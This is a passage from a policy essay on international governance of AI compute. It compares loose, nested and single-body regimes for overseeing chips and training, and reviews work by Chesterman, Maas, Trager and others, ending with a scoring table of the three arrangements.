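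A more modest bargain might be enough at first. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes Washington and Beijing continuing to compete but accepting some monitoring so that neither takes the other by surprise. This would be weaker than a limit on capabilities, and most plausible when neither side could be sure that a temporary lead would last. Even limited monitoring might reveal secrets, so each government would have to decide how much secrecy to risk in exchange for warning.

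The security contest between the United States and China is also less of an obstacle to overseeing everyone else. A nested regime without China could still stop a developer from moving to a country with lax rules that depends on American chips, and could give that country some protection from being arbitrarily refused those chips. It could not stop either superpower from running its own dangerous project.

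### Who would build it?

Matthijs Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, returned to the subject in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Chesterman's review, Maas studies AI governance partly as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, and sees some advantages in that arrangement, such as room to experiment and learn. Maas declines to offer a single blueprint.

Chesterman agrees that no single blueprint will work, but objects that Maas says too little about who has the power to build anything. He counts more than 400 uses of "we" in the book. Governments control markets and chips, while a few companies decide what to build, how safe to make it and when to release it. He sees little incentive for either group to use these powers towards a common end. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to act on digital technology, but only called on companies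 to respect human rights.

This objection is weaker for compute than for AI in general, because chips are the part of AI that governments still control most. Chesterman himself cites American export controls as evidence of state power, though he adds that the fate of the Diffusion Rule shows how unreliable that power is. Companies and foreign governments would hesitate to build a system that depends on American licences, because the next president might handle them quite differently.

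Chesterman also argues that major new institutions usually need a crisis. The UN followed the Second World War, and the IAEA followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Montreal Protocol is an exception, though its signatories had much clearer scientific agreement about the danger than governments have about AI. Trager and colleagues were more optimistic. They pointed out that ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, needed no treaty. They thought a summit could lead to agreement on the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months, but three years later nobody certifies countries in this way.

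Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, contend that governments can constrain the development and release of leading models in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. That would make any of the three arrangements easier to run. But somebody must still be willing to act on the violations that auditors find, and Chesterman doubts that willingness.

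Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three approaches: stopping advanced AI from spreading, verifying that countries follow agreed rules, and giving one international body a monopoly on it. They concluded that nobody could yet say which was most feasible, but they thought some policies would be valuable under all three. A register of advanced chips is a good candidate. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring one, and Belfield estimates that it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. With a register, governments would already know where many of the chips were if a crisis made them willing to act.

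### Scoring the three arrangements

The scores below are judgements, and they assume that the main chip suppliers take part.

| Danger | Loose overlap | Nested authorities | Single body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capture** | **Fair.** Many bodies can expose abuse, but few can undo a decision by the US Commerce Department. | **Fair.** National and international bodies can check each other, but the suppliers still control the chips. | **Poor.** Whoever captures the body gains power over developers everywhere. |
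| **Forum-shopping** | **Poor.** Developers can look for lenient hosts, though American rules follow the chips. | **Good.** A lenient country risks its chips and its export markets. | **Good.** Developers have nowhere else to go if every major country joins. |
| **Gaps** | **Poor.** Each body covers a different part of the activity. | **Fair.** Members must cover sites, companies and training, but military projects and non-members may escape. | **Good** at first, but possibly worse as the technology changes. |
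| **Deadlock** | **Good.** Each government can act alone. | **Fair.** National regulators can act while the international body argues over new standards. | **Poor.** Rivals must agree to create the body and probably to change its rules. |

Nested authorities are the only arrangement without a poor score, but adding up the scores would treat all four dangers as equally bad. If one missed training run could be catastrophic, gaps and forum-shopping matter most, and a single body looks better. If the greater fear is that a government will use chips to punish its critics, capture matters most. The choice between loose overlap and nested authorities then depends largely on whether suppliers accept a duty to supply. Without that duty, an international certificate could make an American refusal to supply look impartial while doing little to prevent it.

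The scores would change if the United States stayed out. Other countries could still certify one another and restrict imports, but they could not promise American chips to countries that complied or withhold them from countries that didn't. The nested system's protection against forum-shopping would then depend mainly on access to the European market and on the equipment and memory that other suppliers control.
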